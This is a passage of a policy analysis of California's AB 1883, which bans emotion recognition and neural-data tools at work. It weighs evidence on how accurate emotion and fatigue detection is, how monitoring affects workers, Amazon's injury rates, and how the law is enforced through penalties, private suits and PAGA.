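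Face-reading software also becomes less accurate outside ideal conditions. Committee staff cited the company Affectiva as proof that emotion tools exist. Its AFFDEX software judged whether an expression was positive or negative with 73% accuracy on pictures of textbook expressions but only 55% on video of moving faces, according to a validation study cited in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*. People are not clearly more accurate. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports that software typically classifies 50% to 70% of spontaneous expressions correctly, and human observers 15% to 65%. These ranges come from different studies, so they don't prove that software is more accurate than people.

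### What the person actually felt

The best-known challenge to emotion recognition concerns whether facial expressions reliably show what people feel. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, 2019), a review by psychologists and computer scientists, examined the common belief that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. It relied partly on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face, such as a scowl for anger, in only 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

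So a scowl is some evidence of anger, but an employer that looks for scowls will miss most angry people and may flag people who aren't angry. Most of the studies didn't report how often people made the expected face without feeling the emotion, but Barrett pointed out that people can deliberately make even the kind of smile that wrinkles the eyes, long considered a sign of real happiness.

The link also seems to vary by emotion. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, people watched emotional videos and rated their own feelings while software scored their faces. The scores closely tracked self-reported joy but had no significant relationship with sadness. The sad videos produced only faint expressions, so stronger sadness might have been easier to detect. But call-center agents' expressions of sadness are also likely to be faint, since agents have a reason to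 hide it.

For voices, the most direct test comes from *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026). The researchers trained models on listeners' labels from the MSP-Podcast dataset, then compared the models' predictions with speakers' own ratings. One set of recordings contained 273 unscripted monologues, whose speakers had rated their feelings right after talking. The researchers measured agreement separately for how calm or excited and how negative or positive people felt, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

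When rating excitement, one audio model had an agreement of 0.48 with outside listeners but only 0.03 with the speakers themselves. The listeners' ratings of excitement also had essentially no agreement with the speakers'. For negative and positive feelings, most models' agreement with the speakers' ratings was about 0.3.

The results were much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model to rate how personally significant each monologue was. Agreement between a language model's predictions of negative or positive feeling and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 for the most significant monologues and close to zero for the least significant. An agent explaining a billing error would probably rank near the bottom of that range, and one telling a colleague about a divorce near the top.

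Emotions are also hard to read from written text. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who labeled the emotions in their own posts using 27 emotions and a neutral option. Other people and five language models then labeled the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models scored about 40 for matching the users' own labels, and the human readers scored about 30. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and already did better than people on most emotions.

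In the simulated customer service chats studied in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside readers sometimes labeled a message neutral when its writer had reported being annoyed. The writers were playing customers, but agents have more reason than customers to keep annoyance out of their messages.

Voices and bodies may still carry some information about feelings. *Voice as objective biomarker of stress* found that when people were put under physical stress with cold water, changes in pitch and sound quality were linked to cortisol, a stress hormone. But *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress* found that the voice reflected stress in the body and not negative feeling on its own. Software might therefore detect that an agent is under strain but not whether the agent is anxious, angry or just rushing.

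Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, has the same limitation. Barrett found that it can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that it also rises in many other emotional states.

Self-reports are also imperfect, because people may not notice their own emotions or may struggle to put them into words. The software is therefore not always wrong when its result differs from a self-report, but there is no better standard to test it against. Barrett's review found no physical measurement that reliably separates one emotion from another.

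Employers have a reasonable answer to much of this evidence. A company that coaches agents on their tone mainly cares how they sound to customers, so listeners' labels are the right standard for that coaching. If the software flags an agent as sounding bored and most customers would agree, the prompt is useful even if the agent is interested in the call. This defense is weaker for a report that labels the agent as disengaged, because a supervisor will probably take the label as a fact about the agent.

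### Tests outside the laboratory

Researchers have long pointed to call centers as a use for this technology. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), which examines the gap between the field's stated aims and its practice, quotes a 2000 paper that proposed software to detect when an automated call should go to a human operator. That software would read the caller's emotions, not the agent's, and good results with callers wouldn't necessarily hold for agents.

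*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) is one of two tests from that year that used real conversations in health care. It tested how well models detected frustration in patients' calls to automated voice agents, using a collection of more than 2,000 calls. The models did worse on real patients than on actors. Patients' turns differed in length from the actors' lines, but a gap of about eight points remained after the researchers matched the two for length. Phone-line quality didn't explain the gap either, since it lowered one model's score from 83.3% to 82.2% and raised the other's from 80.0% to 83.3%.

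The other test was much less favorable. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tried free tools on recordings of medical appointments. Two of them had a weighted accuracy of only about 24%. Weighted accuracy is normally the share of all utterances labeled correctly. Most of the speech was emotionally neutral, so these two tools could score that low only by mislabeling more than half of the neutral speech. In a workplace, such mistakes would mean flagging workers for emotions they hadn't shown.

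*Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms* followed call-center operators in Japan over time to see whether voice analysis could give early warning of depressive symptoms. The sample was small, and detecting lasting depression is different from detecting a bad mood on one call.

These studies tested research systems, free tools and general-purpose models. They don't show how accurate Cogito's call-center software is, and it could do better on the kind of calls its makers designed it for. To test the software, an employer would need recordings from its own call center and agents' private ratings of how they had felt, because agents might not answer honestly if they thought a supervisor could see the ratings.

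### Whose emotions the software misreads

The California Federation of Labor Unions argued that emotion recognition may not account for cultural differences in expression. Some evidence supports this concern, but much of it is about related technologies.

The most direct results concern gender. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech emotion software scored higher for female speakers than for male speakers. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) introduced a benchmark for gender gaps in newer speech models, which its authors believed was the first of its kind. Companies could therefore use these models to judge emotion before researchers had a standard way to check them for gender bias.

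For race, accent and disability, the two papers mostly point to problems with speech recognition, which turns speech into text. *CO-VADA* describes it as working less well for some accents and dialects, and much worse for people with speech disorders such as dysarthria, a weakness of the muscles used in speaking. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* cites racial disparities in commercial products. Many emotion recognition systems also analyze a transcript, so if the software gets an agent's words wrong, it may misjudge their mood too.

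*Mismatching Expressions* found that autistic and non-autistic people move their faces differently when expressing anger, happiness and sadness. Software that learned to read emotions mainly from non-autistic faces could easily misread an autistic employee, though the study measured facial movements and didn't test a workplace product.

People make similar mistakes. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, readers who shared an author's age group, gender and race scored 32 out of 100 for matching the author's labels, compared with 28 for readers who differed on at least two of the three. The gap is small but statistically significant, and it matters for software because people supply the labels. If labelers tend to hear one group's ordinary speech as aggressive, a model trained on their labels probably will too. Telling the language models an author's age, gender and race improved their results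 only slightly.

A supervisor who listens to calls may also be biased, so software is not necessarily less fair than the person it assists. But a biased product can affect every call center that uses it, rather than just one supervisor's team.

### Brain sensors and fatigue

The evidence for detecting fatigue from brain activity is stronger than for detecting emotions. Barrett reported that researchers had found patterns of brain activity for anger, sadness and fear, but that the patterns differed from one study to the next. Changes in theta and alpha activity, by contrast, are an established sign of fatigue.

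van Klaren, Maij and colleagues (2024), in *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*, tested electrodes worn around the ear at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They measured 12 people before and after a short night's sleep and a day of office work, and compared the readings with a sleepiness questionnaire and a reaction-time test. Alpha activity rose after the lost sleep, as expected. But a change in the average of 12 people doesn't show that the device can tell when one particular pilot or truck driver is too tired to work.

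Other studies did classify individual moments as alert or drowsy, with high reported accuracy. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a review, describes an ear device that was about 93% accurate in tests on nine people. According to the review, many studies are small and cover only one task. It also reports that an Emotiv headset's recordings of brain responses to sounds looked much like those from laboratory equipment. This shows that the headset picks up real brain signals, but not that an employer can use them to measure concentration.

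The accuracy figures are also hard to compare because researchers define drowsiness differently. *Improved drowsiness detection in drivers through optimum pairing of EEG features* lists several earlier systems that used only one or two EEG channels.

| What counted as drowsiness | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Slow reactions when the car drifted out of its lane | 82.8% |
| The driver pressed a button on feeling drowsy | 90.4% |
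| Standard scoring of sleep stages | 81% |
| How much of the time the eyelids were closed | 91.9% |

The last row weakens the case for brain sensors. A dashboard camera can measure eyelid closure directly, without collecting neural data. If a brain sensor mainly reproduces that measurement, an employer could use the camera instead. Brain activity might give a warning before the eyes begin to close, but a test that scores the sensor against eyelid closure can't show that.

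Laboratory systems with many electrodes are uncomfortable to wear for long and interrupt work, according to *Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG*. Since 2022 researchers have tried simpler devices on oil workers, construction workers and crane drivers, but the studies the paper lists had only 12 to 16 participants each. In most of these studies, researchers judged fatigue by asking the workers how sleepy they felt.

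Wenco says its SmartCap produces "highly accurate measures of alertness and fatigue impairment", in marketing quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's April analysis. The studies of ear devices make the claim plausible but can't confirm it, because the SmartCap is a different device. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow many workers over ordinary shifts and count missed fatigue and false alarms.

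### Why most alerts can be false

Even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when it looks for something rare. In a hypothetical example, a call center handles 1,000 calls, and the agent is distressed during 50 of them. The software detects distress in 80% of those 50 calls (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alert on 90% of the other calls (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
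|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Agent is not distressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts, about 30%, are correct. Calls without distress are 19 times as common as calls with it, so even a 10% error rate on them produces 95 false alerts.

The vendor could still truthfully advertise 89.5% accuracy, since the software is right about 895 of the 1,000 calls. Software that never gave an alert would be 95% accurate without detecting anyone. An employer therefore learns little from a single accuracy figure without also knowing how common the emotion is.

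The employer could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but the software would then miss more distressed agents. If sensitivity fell to 50% and specificity rose to 98%, there would be 25 true alerts and 19 false ones. Most alerts would now be correct, but half the distressed agents would get no help. The better threshold depends on how the employer uses the alerts. A false alert does little harm if it only leads a supervisor to offer a break, but an agent could lose a bonus if alerts count toward a performance score.

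Looking at a month of calls instead of one helps only if the errors are random. An agent whose natural voice sounds flat may set off the software every day, so a longer record would make the mistake look more convincing. Differences in error rates between groups also add up over many calls. Suppose the 950 calls without distress are split evenly between two groups of agents, and the false-alert rate is 5% for one group and 15% for the other. There are still 95 false alerts in total, but about 24 are for the first group and 71 for the second.

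### If the tools get better

Opponents of a ban can fairly reply that the technology is improving. Feng and colleagues noted that the best team in an earlier contest on eight emotions scored only about 35 on macro-F1. MEDUSA scored 43. General-purpose models are also advancing quickly, and the ones that outperformed human readers in the experiment by Li and colleagues are now well out of date. In the call-center example, raising sensitivity to 90% and specificity to 99% would produce 45 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so more than 80% would be correct.

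Software that gets better at matching listeners' judgments won't necessarily get equally better at identifying what speakers feel. A model that copied human listeners perfectly would also copy their mistakes. To do better, developers need recordings in which speakers have rated their own emotions, but El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two collections of speech with self-ratings of the kind they needed. Employers could collect more by asking their staff for such ratings, but they would then be gathering the information that supporters of AB 1883 want to keep private.

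More accurate software would strengthen the unions' argument about privacy, though it would undercut the one about errors. Employers would then have to show that the benefits of knowing how their staff feel are worth the loss of privacy.

The monologue study suggests that this shift has already begun for some kinds of speech. The software's predictions were best when people talked about matters of great personal importance, which are also what employees would most want to keep from an employer. For routine talk, the predictions had almost no connection with the speakers' feelings, so the stronger objection is still that the labels are wrong.

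## What monitoring does to workers, output and safety

Monitoring can affect workers even when the software misreads them, because people may work differently when they know they are being monitored. Bryan told the Senate labor committee that high-tech surveillance in pursuit of productivity leaves workers "prone to increased injuries, accidents, stress, and burnout". Employers said some of the same tools keep people safe, and committee staff accepted that monitoring may also raise productivity. Researchers have tested several of these claims, but mostly for electronic monitoring in general, which ranges from keystroke logs to recorded calls.

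### Performance, satisfaction and stress

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples. On average, electronically monitored workers had slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10), while monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01).

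These effects are small. Suppose a call center has 200 agents and monitors half of them. With a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, about 54 of the 100 monitored agents would be in the more stressed half of the staff, compared with 46 of the 100 unmonitored agents. Monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress (the square of the correlation). The correlation with performance is so close to zero that monitored and unmonitored agents would do about equally well.

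A small average effect can still matter if many workers are monitored. In a letter that Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted in 2025, the California Federation of Labor Unions cited a survey in which 68% of US workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. The figure was 88% at companies with 1,000 or more workers and 43% at smaller ones.

Correlations alone also can't show that monitoring causes the stress. A company with demanding targets may be more likely to buy monitoring software, and its workers might be just as stressed without it. An average of zero for performance could come from some workplaces where monitoring helps and others where it does harm.

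Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes where organizations monitored them more openly and less invasively, but that monitored workers were slightly more stressed whatever form the monitoring took. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance. This suggests that the notices in the failed AB 1898 might have improved workers' attitudes without reducing their stress much. It also gives some indirect support to a ban on the most invasive tools, such as those that record brain activity.

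An older meta-analysis, Carroll (2006), found that more electronic monitoring went with better performance. It looked at monitoring as a way of giving workers feedback, which may explain why its result differs from the later one. A call-center agent who hears what went wrong on a call can do better on the next one, but can't learn from a keystroke count that only a manager sees.

*The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) reports two field studies of how often call centers monitor employees electronically. In the first, which followed employees over time, call quality was better when assessments were closer together. The second matched reports from supervisors and employees with monitoring data from two call centers. Frequent checks may well improve calls, although supervisors who check often may also be better at training people. AB 1883 doesn't limit how often employers can assess call quality,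 but they must do it without inferring the agent's mood.

### Software as the supervisor

People seem to resent monitoring more when software does it. According to a summary of Cornell University research quoted by Senate Judiciary Committee staff, organizations that use AI to monitor workers could expect more complaints, lower productivity and more people wanting to quit. People also felt they lost more autonomy when AI tools monitored them than when humans did.

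This gives the unions a better explanation of why AB 1883 lets a supervisor, but not software, listen for irritation in an agent's voice. According to Emily Zitek, one of the Cornell researchers, problems start when people feel that an evaluation is happening "automatically, straight from the data" and they can't put it in context. An agent has no way to tell the software that the last caller was abusive, as they could tell a supervisor.

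The same research also supports an argument against the ban. People objected less when they believed the technology was meant to help them improve, which is how vendors sell tone coaching. AB 1883 bans tone coaching even if only the agent sees the prompts. But Cogito's software also sent reports to supervisors, so agents had good reason to see it as an evaluation.

Committee staff also summarized findings from the federal Government Accountability Office, which reported that constant surveillance can increase workers' stress and anxiety. One call-center worker described "an enormous amount of stress" and blamed both the pressure to sell and the many ways managers could monitor workers. AB 1883 could affect some of that monitoring, but it doesn't change sales targets.

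### What emotion recognition adds

None of these studies isolates emotion recognition, so they can suggest how people respond to monitoring but can't show how the effects change when the software also reads moods. In the committee record, the Federation described how MetLife and Humana used their software but gave no measurements of agents' stress, sick leave or resignations. In the letters quoted there, the business coalition defended tools that flag bad behavior toward customers but gave no evidence that customers got better service.

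A useful trial would need at least two groups of agents doing the same work. The employer would record and grade both groups' calls but give only one group prompts about its tone, so any difference between the groups would come from the prompts. Comparing prompted agents with unmonitored agents would mix up the effect of reading emotions with the effect of recording calls at all. The trial would also have to last for months, because prompts that only seem odd at first might become exhausting after several weeks.

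Software that checks agents' tone may add more stress than monitoring does on average. Agents already have to sound friendly however they feel, and the software makes them do so on every call instead of the few a supervisor hears. It also often misreads emotions in routine speech, and wrong prompts would add to the strain. But a prompt that helps an agent calm an angry caller could reduce stress. The general research on monitoring doesn't show which of these effects is stronger.

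### Driver cameras and fatigue alerts

Employers made their most specific claims about safety. The business coalition wanted to keep in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving, and Wenco sells its brain-sensing SmartCap as protection against fatigue. The parts of the coalition's letters quoted in the committee papers contain no crash figures. The SmartCap marketing that Assembly privacy committee staff quoted describes how accurately the device measures fatigue, not how many accidents it prevents.

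An alert prevents an accident only if the device detects fatigue early enough, the driver takes the alarm seriously, and the driver is able to stop. Taking an alarm seriously is harder after a week of false ones. If the delivery schedule leaves no time for a rest, the alarm may only wake the driver for a few minutes.

Fewer alerts are therefore weak evidence of fewer crashes. Alerts might fall because drivers are sleeping better, or because someone made the device less sensitive. Before-and-after comparisons of crashes can also mislead, because a company that buys cameras after an unusually bad year would probably have fewer crashes the next year even without them.

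Even a fair comparison needs a lot of vehicles, because crashes are rare. Suppose two similar fleets have 1,000 trucks each, and only one has cameras. In a year, the fleet with cameras has 40 crashes, 20% fewer than the other fleet's 50. If both fleets had the same risk, they would still differ by at least 10 crashes about three times in ten by chance.

Employers can almost certainly keep using eyelid cameras even if AB 1883's ban covers the brain-sensing cap, so the more useful comparison is between the two devices. If the ban does cover the cap, the loss in safety is the number of accidents that the cap would have prevented and the camera would not. That number could be close to zero for truck drivers. It could be higher in jobs where a camera can't see the worker's face, or if brain activity gives an earlier warning.

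### Amazon's injury rate and the 30% claim

Supporters' main evidence on physical harm concerned Amazon. In a statement to the Senate labor committee, included on the CalMatters page, Bryan cited a US Senate committee report on the company's algorithmic quotas, then said that Amazon warehouses have injury rates "30% higher than other warehouses".

The majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee wrote that report, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), under chairman Bernie Sanders. They used records that employers must give OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. An injury is recordable if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, time off, lighter duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. The injury rate is the number of recordable cases, including a small share of illnesses, per 100 full-time workers per year.

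Amazon's rate in 2023 was 6.54. How bad that looks depends on the comparison.

| Comparison group, 2023 | Injuries per 100 workers | How Amazon compared |
|---|---|---|
| All warehouses, including Amazon's | 4.8 | 36% higher |
| Warehouses with 1,000 or more workers, including Amazon's | 5.4 | 21% higher |
| All warehouses except Amazon's | Shown only in a chart | Nearly double |

The Senate staff put the first gap at 31% instead of 36%, apparently because they calculated it from OSHA's records, while the 4.8 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Bryan's 30% is close to the staff's figure, but it compares Amazon with the average for all warehouses, and Amazon is large enough to pull that average up. Bryan said "other warehouses", and Amazon's rate was nearly twice theirs, so the claim in the committee record is too low.

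Amazon prefers the comparison with large warehouses, those with 1,000 or more workers. Senate staff called this misleading because only 40% of Amazon's own warehouses are that large. Amazon also runs 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size, so most of the warehouses in the comparison are its own.

Figures from the National Employment Law Project and other workers' groups, reported by The Nation (2024), suggest that warehouse size doesn't explain most of the gap, though it could explain part of it if big warehouses are more dangerous whoever runs them. Amazon had 79% of the jobs at warehouses with at least 1,000 workers but 86% of the injuries, which makes its injury rate about 63% higher than at other companies' large warehouses. Its rate was also almost three times Walmart's. The groups campaign for workers, but they used OSHA's data.

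Amazon says its warehouses have become safer. Its injury rate fell by about 27% between 2019 and 2023, but using 2019 as the starting year makes the improvement look bigger.

| Year | Amazon | All warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

According to the Senate HELP Committee, the rate was 24% higher in 2019 than in 2017. By 2023 it was only about 10% below its 2017 level, and nearly all the improvement since 2019 came in the first year.

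In its public reply, Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and accused the committee of twisting information to support a false narrative. Amazon had earlier said its injury rate was high because it reported injuries more diligently than its rivals, according to GBH's *California bill passes giving Amazon warehouse workers power to fight speed quotas* (2021). That could explain some of the gap with its rivals. But the Senate staff suspected that Amazon's on-site first aid clinics were keeping some injuries out of the official count, which would make the true rate even higher.

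### Whether the tracking causes the injuries

A high injury rate at a heavily monitored company doesn't prove that monitoring injures people. Amazon's warehouses differ from others in many ways besides monitoring, including their robots and the delivery speeds Amazon promises. The argument for a link is that scanners and workstation computers measure how fast people work, and managers use the figures to enforce a pace that wears out workers' backs and shoulders.

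Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that at warehouses with robots, Amazon expected people to take up to 450 items an hour out of storage, or one every eight seconds. People putting items into storage had to handle up to 350 an hour. Amazon also measured how long each task took and how long someone had been inactive. Workers said in filings with the National Labor Relations Board, as summarized by Assembly privacy committee staff, that 30 minutes of "time off task" in a day could bring a written warning and 120 minutes could get them fired.

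Amazon says it has no "fixed quotas". Senate staff answered that the targets vary between buildings and jobs but that workers still face discipline for missing them. Nearly 500 workers sent staff their stories and staff held 135 interviews, but people who had been hurt were probably more likely to volunteer. Amazon gave them only 285 documents, almost half of them training materials for first aid staff.

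The strongest evidence that pace causes injuries comes from an internal Amazon study called Soteria. During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed requirements. The Soteria team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended keeping them, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Company leaders refused, saying the changes might "negatively impact" productivity, and later told the team to look for ways to improve productivity instead.

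This is better evidence than a comparison between companies because it shows what happened when one company changed its own rules, but it is not a controlled experiment. The pandemic also changed how many people came to work and what customers ordered, and either could have affected injuries. A separate Amazon team that reviewed the findings blamed the injuries on workers' "frailty". The Senate HELP Committee described a second internal study, Project Elderwand, which identified a maximum number of repetitions for preventing back injuries among workers who pick items. Workers regularly exceeded that limit, and Amazon declined to impose it.

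The pandemic policy suspended discipline for slow work. Nothing in the account suggests that Amazon switched off its scanners, so the reduction in risk probably came from a change in how managers used the data. Using scanners only to track packages need not hurt anyone. The harm comes from setting targets that are too fast and penalizing workers who miss them, though constant measurement makes both much easier to enforce.

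California already has a law aimed at those targets, AB 701 of 2021. It requires companies to disclose productivity quotas at their warehouses, as the Los Angeles Times' *California takes on Amazon, advancing a bill that regulates tough warehouse work* (2021) reported when the bill passed the State Senate. Lorena Gonzalez, then an Assembly member and now president of the Federation, said it would give warehouse workers a voice "even when their supervisor is an algorithm". The law forbids quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules, and bars employers from punishing anyone who misses such a quota. It addresses the cause of the injuries much more directly than AB 1883 does.

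### Which harms the ban can reduce

AB 1883 can reduce only the harm that comes from reading emotions or collecting neural data, but most of the measured harm comes from monitoring that remains legal.

| Harm | Likely source | What AB 1883 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strain of having software judge one's mood on every call | Emotion recognition | Employers must stop |
| Discipline based on a false mood label | Emotion recognition | Employers must stop |
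| Worry about what a brain sensor reveals | Neural data | Employers must stop, unless a court exempts safety uses |
| Stress from recorded calls, keystroke logs and activity scores | General monitoring | Nothing |
| Strains and back injuries from fast, repetitive work | Pace tracking and quotas | Nothing |
| Skipped bathroom and water breaks | Tracking of time off task | Nothing, though AB 701 limits warehouse quotas |

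A call center that turns off its tone-coaching software but keeps recording calls, timing breaks and ranking agents will remove one of several sources of stress. If monitoring as a whole has as small an effect as the meta-analyses suggest, the average improvement may be too small for agents to notice, though it could be much larger for the few whose voices the software repeatedly misread.

Employers probably won't lose much output either. On average, monitoring has almost no relationship with performance, and the call-center evidence in its favor concerns frequent checks on call quality, which remain legal. A company whose tone coach does help agents could lose more. It could show that the coach helps only by running a trial of the tone prompts themselves, and from January it can't run one on its employees in California.

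Warehouse workers will see the least change. Amazon could keep every measurement in the Senate report, including the scanners, hourly rates and count of idle minutes, without breaking AB 1883. Amazon's injury record is a good reason to enforce the quota law, and it also supported the clause on workplace laws that legislators removed from AB 1883 in July. But it provides very little evidence about whether employers should be allowed to read emotions.

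## Who enforces the law and what a violation costs

Section 1582 of the Labor Code lets the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce AB 1883, but doesn't require either to act. An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, and a court can also order it to stop using the tool.

### What the Labor Commissioner and prosecutors can do

The Labor Commissioner's division mostly pursues unpaid wages and retaliation against workers who complain. AB 1883 borrows the procedures for those cases, which give the Commissioner four main powers:

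1. The Commissioner can investigate an alleged violation.
2. During the investigation, the Commissioner can order temporary relief, such as telling a call center to switch off its tone coach.
3. The Commissioner can issue a citation with a penalty, which the employer can contest at a hearing.
4. The Commissioner can sue the employer in a superior court.

Public prosecutors include the Attorney General, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsels. They can sue without waiting for the Commissioner.

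Either enforcer can ask a court for attorney's fees and for a preliminary injunction, which would make the employer stop using the tool before trial. The injunction could matter more than the penalty to a company that relies on a banned tool.

The law also mentions punitive damages, but oddly lists them as a form of injunctive relief. California courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and only on top of compensation for actual harm. AB 1883 no longer says that anyone can recover such compensation, because the words "damages caused by the violation" were removed along with the clause on private lawsuits. Punitive damages may therefore be hard to win. Fresno County listed them among its concerns, but state law generally shields public bodies from them.

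The Attorney General may not bring many cases. In an April analysis that CalMatters includes, Assembly Appropriations Committee staff wrote that the state Department of Justice was unlikely to sue employers under the bill. That version still allowed workers to sue, so the department might see more need to act now.

Local prosecutors could sue public employers, but a county counsel normally defends the county and is unlikely to sue it. Public employees will probably depend mainly on the Labor Commissioner.

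Prosecutors may also have only two years to use the law. AB 1883 lets them enforce it under a chapter of the Labor Code whose general grant of authority ends on 1 January 2029. Unless legislators extend that date, prosecutors would then have to persuade a court that AB 1883 itself authorizes them to enforce it.

### Up to $500 for each violation

The law does not define a violation. If a call center uses an unlawful tone coach on 200 employees for 20 shifts each, the maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation.

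| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool at all | 1 | $500 |
| Each employee | 200 | $100,000 |
| Each employee in each two-week pay period | 400 | $200,000 |
| Each employee on each shift | 4,000 | $2 million |

If the penalty were $500 in total, the employer would pay $2.50 per employee, which would hardly deter anyone. At the other extreme, a court could count every use of the software as a violation. If each agent took 40 calls a shift, there would be 160,000 violations and a maximum penalty of $80 million. Barnes & Thornburg called the $500 figure modest on its own, but warned that it could add up quickly if violations "are counted per employee, per use, or per incident".

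The February and March versions set the penalty at up to $500 "per employee for each violation". Bryan removed "per employee" in April. An employer could argue that legislators meant to stop the penalty from rising with the size of the workforce.

A law passed the year before supports that argument, because it shows that legislators know how to specify the unit of a penalty when they want to. SB 294 of 2025 requires employers to tell workers about certain legal rights, and its enforcement clause closely resembles AB 1883's. The law sets a penalty of up to $500 "per employee", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It also sets a separate penalty of $500 a day, capped at $10,000, for failing to notify the emergency contact of an employee arrested at work, according to JD Supra's *Employment Laws Coming to California in 2026*.

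But deleting "per employee" doesn't prove that the drafters wanted a single penalty for each tool. They may have thought the words made little difference, since the official digest already described the penalty as $500 "for each violation" when the text still said "per employee". No committee analysis explains the deletion. The ban also concerns the use of AI "on employees" to read "an individual's emotional state", so reading 200 people's emotions could naturally count as 200 violations.

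Counting violations by employee seems most likely, because it fits the wording of the ban and avoids both a trivial penalty and an enormous one. An enforcer could also argue for counting by pay period, as California's minimum-wage penalty law does, but AB 1883 adopts only that law's procedures. Whatever the unit, the words "up to" let a court or the Commissioner set a lower amount, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would limit the most extreme totals.

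### The dispute over private lawsuits

Until mid-August, the bill let workers and their unions sue employers directly. The business coalition told the Senate labor committee that "any misstep in interpreting or implementing" the bill's broad requirements could get a business of any size sued. Fresno County said the right to sue would expose public agencies to "severe litigation risk".

These fears were reasonable when the bill had seven prohibitions, some of which arguably covered ordinary cameras. They are less reasonable for a law with only two, because most employers can avoid liability by not using emotion recognition or brain sensors. But a mining company that relied on the safety clause to use a fatigue cap could still have faced a lawsuit from any employee who read the clause differently.

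The unions' letters quoted in the committee papers defend the bans but don't discuss who should enforce them. The main argument for private lawsuits is that an agency with limited staff has to choose its cases and may never pursue one against a small call center. If workers could sue, one with a strong case wouldn't have to wait for the agency, and the chance of recovering attorney's fees would make it easier to find a lawyer.

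Letting workers sue would have helped most with tools they could already see, and would have done less to uncover hidden software. A worker has to suspect that a tool exists before suing over it, and a lawyer needs some basis for the claim before a court will make the employer hand over its records.

### Whether employees can still sue

Legislators removed the clause on private lawsuits, but Section 1582(d)(2) still says that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" may recover a penalty. One violation can lead to a statutory penalty, which goes to the employee, or to a civil penalty, but not both.

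Employees probably can't sue for the $500 themselves. The section's clause on court remedies now mentions only lawsuits by the Commissioner and prosecutors, and the August amendment was meant to end private lawsuits. California courts generally let people sue under a statute only when legislators clearly intended it. An employee's lawyer could still argue that the sentence about the $500 must give employees some way to claim it, because otherwise the word "employee" would have no purpose.

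A change on 21 August further weakens the employee's argument. Earlier versions let the Commissioner use Section 98 of the Labor Code, which provides hearings on individual employees' claims, but the final text drops that reference. The sentence now probably means only that the Commissioner or a prosecutor can collect the penalty on an employee's behalf, though no court has ruled on it.

Employees have a better argument under the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), a 2004 California law. It lets an employee affected by a Labor Code violation sue in place of the state, as Bertagna, Falk and Kumar (2024) of the law firm Paul Hastings explain. The employee can also sue on behalf of coworkers and former employees.

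California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) appears to apply to AB 1883, because AB 1883 is part of the Labor Code, has a civil penalty that a state agency can collect, and doesn't mention an exemption from PAGA. Legislators have written such exemptions elsewhere, for example for some unionized construction workers. Senate Appropriations Committee staff described PAGA in their first analysis of AB 1883, but didn't say whether it would apply.

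Employers could argue that a PAGA lawsuit would bring back what legislators removed in August. That argument is not very strong, because California courts treat a PAGA claim as the state's claim rather than the employee's. They have also allowed PAGA lawsuits over Labor Code rules that give employees no direct right to sue.

Section 1582(d)(2) may imply that PAGA applies. California's law on late wages has a similar "but not both" rule, which makes employees choose between claiming a statutory penalty and enforcing a civil penalty through PAGA.

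The question remains unsettled. Barnes & Thornburg's note on the bill discusses the size of the penalties but not PAGA.

A PAGA lawsuit would be less attractive to employees than the right they lost. Before suing, they must notify the state and give it time to investigate. Under reforms passed in 2024, the state generally keeps 65% of the penalties and employees share the rest. If a court imposed the full $100,000 in the call-center example, the 200 employees would get an average of $175 each. The lawyers' fees might worry the employer more than the penalties.

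### Money and staff

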